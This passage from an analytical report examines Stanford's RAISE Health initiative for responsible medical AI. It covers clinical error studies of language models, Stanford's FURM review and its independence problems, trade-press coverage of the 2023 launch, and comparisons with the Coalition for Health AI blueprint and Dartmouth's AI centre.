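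Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are harder for a busy doctor to notice than bad advice. The scoring was strict and often counted an action as missing when a model had only implied it, so these are not rates of harm to real patients.

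In a randomised trial, 101 doctors wrote better plans with access to an AI model, GPT-5.4, than without it. But they often left out good recommendations the model had given them, and they scored lower than the leading models did alone. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the model. Doctors evidently need to learn how to work with these systems, which is a good argument for funding a curriculum like IMPACT, whether or not IMPACT itself succeeds.

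Stanford opened a second call on 2 November 2026, again for five one-year grants of up to $100,000. Applications are due by 19 January 2027, according to Stanford HAI's *RAISE Health Seed Grants*.

### Can Stanford set its own standards?

An obvious objection is that Stanford builds AI, uses it on patients and also wants to write the rules for it. Minor had counted Stanford's closeness to Silicon Valley as a strength. Stanford Health Care has since built ChatEHR, a program that lets staff ask questions about medical records by chat. The technology office says that all AI initiatives go through FURM, so Stanford presumably evaluates ChatEHR itself.

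The grants have a similar problem. Koyejo and Langlotz were two of the initiative's four faculty co-leaders in 2023, and each has a part in one of the five funded projects. They are well qualified, and some overlap was likely because only Stanford researchers were eligible. But Stanford did not say in the call or the announcement who chose the winners or how it handled conflicts of interest, a strange omission for a programme about transparency.

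Priya Singh, Stanford's medical strategy chief, made the case for shared standards in an interview with Dorman and Larsen of the consultancy Brunswick. She said that single organisations could set internal standards, but that AI in health "requires shared guidelines, clear accountability and collaboration" among health care, universities and industry. Her position fits with Li's wish for trusted outside assessors and Minor's expectation of government policy. It also partly answers the objection, because rules that many institutions write together are harder for any one of them to bend.

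There is also a practical defence, which is that hospitals have to decide which tools to use before any regulator does, and they know their own patients and staff. For its part of FURM, HEAL-AI interviews eight to ten people about each tool, including patients, and completes the review within 30 days. A panel of ethics experts and a standing panel of patients, whom the lab trains in the basics of AI, read the draft report. The lab says it sometimes helps the hospital decide against a tool. Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* also presents FURM as an open-source framework for other hospitals, so outsiders can examine and criticise the method, as some have.

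Still, an executive committee of leaders from Stanford Health Care and the medical school makes the final decision. Patients can advise the committee, but Stanford has not described any vote for them, which is close to what Downing complained about. Their lack of a vote matters in cases like the documentation tool, which could earn the hospital more while patients paid more. The committee may have had good reasons and a plan to watch the bills, but outsiders have no way to check.

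That seems tolerable when a hospital is choosing its own software, since someone there has to choose and FURM is more thorough than a vendor's sales pitch. It is much less acceptable for standards that other hospitals would have to trust. Those standards need reviewers who do not work for Stanford and published decisions, including refusals.

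## How the press reported the launch

Four specialist outlets reported the launch in June 2023, taking nearly everything they wrote about the initiative from Stanford's release. All four printed Minor's remark that AI could affect every aspect of health and medicine, and every quotation they used was in the release. Their reports differ in what they cut, in a few mistakes, and in the other projects they mentioned. The mentions of other projects are the most useful part of the coverage, because Stanford named no one else working on the same problem in its release.

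### What the reports kept and changed

Healthcare Innovation stayed closest to Stanford's text, though it removed the promotional words "pioneering", "go-to", "trusted" and "groundbreaking". It attributed only the quotations and the list of activities to Stanford. It stated Stanford's claim that scepticism had "skyrocketed" as fact, although the Pew survey could not support it, and did the same with Stanford's closing argument that decision-makers had to deal with safety and ethics first.

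HealthITAnalytics' *Stanford Launches Responsible Health Artificial Intelligence Initiative* paraphrased more, left out the survey, and attributed the argument about public trust to the release. The paraphrase changed one of Stanford's goals from speeding up research on the biggest problems in medicine to speeding up AI research that might solve them. Discovering a drug sooner would meet the goal as Stanford worded it, but building a better AI model that no laboratory used would meet only the paraphrased version.

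The shortest report, Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford Medicine creates initiative focused on ‘responsible’ AI*, makes a similar slip by giving "research in the area" as what is to be accelerated. It also says the platform "advocates for" responsible AI. Stanford had promised a place to find standards, tools and data, and anyone can check whether those exist. Advocacy is a much easier promise to keep, because publishing a newsletter would be enough. The headline puts "responsible" in quotation marks, but the article does not question the word.

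Parker wrote *RAISE-Health initiative launched to address ethical and safety issues around AI* for FMAI Hub, a site run by the publisher Future Science Group. The article kept "pioneering" without quotation marks and listed the three activities as the initiative's objectives, omitting the results they were meant to produce. It also gave Minor's affiliation as HAI, although Conley's copy of the release, which Parker cited, identifies him in its second paragraph as dean of the medical school. Neither Parker nor Becker's mentioned Li. FMAI Hub's readers were therefore not told that a medical dean and a computer scientist were leading the project together, its main distinguishing feature.

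### The international and White House guidance

Parker also mentioned recommendations on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which Stanford had left out. By Parker's account, UNESCO urged its member states to involve patients in all relevant steps of developing an AI program and to pay particular attention to privacy. Stanford's plan was weaker on involving patients. It promised to bring together innovators, experts and decision makers, while patients would receive education and have their interests reflected. Li spoke of engaging "the broader community", but Stanford did not say how. Parker described both efforts but did not compare them.

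The European Commission had also issued ethics guidelines, with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Parker mentioned human oversight, transparency, traceability, accountability and freedom from bias, and wrote that four years later the field was "still struggling with immensely" the problem of bias. This was the closest any of the four reports came to criticism, though Parker was criticizing the field rather than Stanford. The remark still raises a problem for Stanford's plan, because if four years of published principles had not fixed bias, another set was unlikely to fix it unless someone tested products against it.

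HealthITAnalytics mentioned the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 document from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and noted that people were asking how it might apply to health care. The publication also named a group that had already been working on an answer.

### The Coalition for Health AI's blueprint

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US group of health systems, universities, companies and other bodies that develops guidance for AI in health care. It started in spring 2022 and had more than 150 member organisations a year later. Kennedy's *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* covered the group's main publication for HealthITAnalytics in April 2023. Yet the outlet's June report omitted the most relevant fact about the coalition, that Stanford Medicine was a founding member. The membership was public and appears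 in the coalition's press release, *CHAI™ Unveils Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2023).

The Coalition for Health AI published its 24-page *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* on 4 April 2023, ten weeks before Stanford's announcement. The document drew on a year of online workshops, and the coalition had released a draft for public comment in October 2022. The acknowledgements name the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation as the funder of the meetings and list the organisations that supplied leadership, including Duke Health, the Mayo Clinic, Johns Hopkins, Google, Microsoft and the data science team at Stanford Medicine. Six federal bodies took part as observers, including the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the White House office behind the AI Bill of Rights.

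Stanford had cited the pace of AI and a poll to argue for action, while the coalition began its case with tools that had failed. It cited a study of 415 published models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting patients' risk from chest images, none of which met its intended purpose. In a second review, all 232 COVID-19 algorithms had a high or unclear risk of bias. Researchers already had many checklists for reporting trials or describing a model, but hospitals had few guides for judging a whole system in use.

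The coalition organised its advice around the qualities that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, uses to describe trustworthy AI. A tool should be useful, safe, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, fair, secure and resilient, and protective of privacy. Some of the coalition's explanations are more exact than the definitions RAISE Health later wrote for its grants. To be safe, a tool must at least leave patients no worse off than current care would. Under fairness, the coalition described "label bias", in which developers train a model to predict a biased stand-in for what they care about. Obermeyer and colleagues had found this fault in the 2019 algorithm. The coalition also wanted hospitals to report failures centrally, since a single hospital might see a rare error only once and never recognise a pattern.

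The coalition's most ambitious proposal was for "assurance labs", independent organisations that would evaluate AI tools submitted by hospitals and developers. Advisers would help small and rural hospitals that could not do this work themselves. Standard legal agreements would shorten negotiations over access to data. Even with these labs, the coalition wanted each model validated on local data or under local conditions.

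Much of this overlaps with what Stanford announced in June:

| Stanford's plan, June 2023 | The coalition's proposals, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| A platform hosting standards, tools, models and data | A registry where patients and clinicians could look up AI tools, and "sandboxes" for testing them |
| A framework of ethical standards and safeguards | A national standard, revised as the technology changes |
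| Regular meetings of experts and decision makers | A continuing coalition that also takes advice from patient groups |
| Education for patients, care providers and researchers | Education for users on how to evaluate AI tools |

Unlike the coalition's plan, Stanford's covered laboratory research, and one university can act without getting 150 organisations to agree. The coalition set no pass marks and left many of the hard decisions, including who would measure a tool's safety and how, to a future "assurance standards guide". It insisted that assurance labs be free of conflicts of interest, but Google and Microsoft had helped to lead the work, so the coalition faced the same doubt about independence as Stanford did.

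Still, the overlap is large enough that Stanford should have explained why a second effort was needed, and its release did not mention the coalition. The omission is stranger because Stanford researchers had influenced the blueprint, a national document that predated RAISE Health. The blueprint cites the paper on APLUS, Stanford's workflow simulator, when discussing what makes an algorithm "useful", and recommends running such simulations before a hospital adopts a tool.

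### Whether the launch was "pioneering"

If "pioneering" meant that Stanford was first to seek ethical standards for medical AI, it was wrong. The coalition had a better claim to being first. Fox reported in *CHAI publishes its blueprint for AI in healthcare* that the coalition was calling its document the first blueprint for effective and responsible use of AI in healthcare. That is also doubtful, since the coalition's own references include the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health.

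Stanford could have defended the narrower claim that it was early to the work as a founding member of the coalition, but it would have had to share the credit. The coalition also made faster progress. According to HIT Consultant (2024), the draft guide it released in June 2024 worked through six examples, including a model that predicts asthma attacks in children, one that reads mammograms, and a generative AI tool for searching medical records. Hospitals need examples like these to apply a principle to a product.

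### Dartmouth's centre and the question of money

Healthcare Innovation added only one sentence to Stanford's text, about a new "Center for Precision Medicine and Artificial Intelligence" at "Dartmouth University". The institution is Dartmouth College, and it named the centre the Center for Precision Health and Artificial Intelligence. The second mistake matters slightly because Duane Compton, dean of Dartmouth's medical school, said in its announcement (Dartmouth, 2023) that precision health is broader than precision medicine, since it includes preventing disease as well as treating it. The rest of the sentence matches the first paragraph of that announcement almost word for word, so the addition, like the rest of the article, came from university publicity.

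The two projects are only loosely alike. Dartmouth planned mainly to build AI, such as diagnostic tools that read medical images, and to test it in clinics before seeking FDA approval. It also promised work on ethics and bias, with the college's ethics institute as a partner. Saeed Hassanpour, the centre's first director, said that this attention to ethics alongside technology made the centre "unique". Dartmouth issued its press release on 5 June, nine days before Stanford called its own combination of ethics and technology pioneering.

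Dartmouth was much more specific about how the centre would run. It named Hassanpour as director, put the dean of medicine in charge, listed members of an advisory committee, and stated that the medical school and the Dartmouth Cancer Center were providing an initial $2 million. Three of the outlets that covered Stanford's launch reported that sum. Becker's Hospital Review put it in the headline of *Dartmouth Hitchcock to get $2M AI center*, and HealthITAnalytics put it in the opening paragraphs of *Dartmouth Launches Center for Artificial Intelligence, Precision Medicine*. Raths (2023) also reported it in Healthcare Innovation, in *Dartmouth Creates Center for Precision Health and Artificial Intelligence*, this time with the centre's correct name.

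So these outlets considered the budget of a university AI project worth reporting. They gave no figure for RAISE Health and did not say that Stanford had provided none. Most likely, they printed what each release contained and asked nothing further. Short trade news often works this way, and it lets busy hospital managers know that a project exists. But it means the four reports are not independent evidence about Stanford's plans, and a claim that appears in all of them still has only one source.

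None of the four quoted an outside expert or critic, or asked when the framework would appear or what authority it would have over hospitals, including Stanford's own. Almost anyone at the Coalition for Health AI, if called, would have raised the question of how the two efforts fitted together. Other trade outlets, such as Fierce Healthcare, may have asked more. A search of *The Stanford Daily*, the student newspaper, and STAT, a health and medicine news site, found no stories about the launch. RAISE Health's own *In The News* page lists no reports of it.

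### Minor's interviews later in 2023

Minor continued to talk to national news organisations about AI that year, including Politico in August and Jo Craven McGinty of *The Wall Street Journal* in October. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI in medicine is both ‘overhyped’ and ‘underhyped,’ says Stanford’s dean* summarises the Politico interview. Minor thought people exaggerated AI's near-term effects, wrongly expecting it to eliminate whole fields of medicine or quickly transform how doctors practise. He also thought they underestimated its long-term effects, because generative models would keep getting more accurate. He said these models were already helping physicians with complex, rare diseases whose details even specialists in a narrow field did not know from memory.

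This account is calmer than the June release, in which Minor said "we have to act with urgency". The two are compatible if standards take years to write and hospitals need them before the large changes arrive. But the calmer account shifts the case for RAISE Health from an emergency to a long period of preparation, which needs steady funding and a timetable more than a quick launch. Becker's summary of the interview does not mention RAISE Health, but it is only a few paragraphs long and could easily have left out a passing reference.
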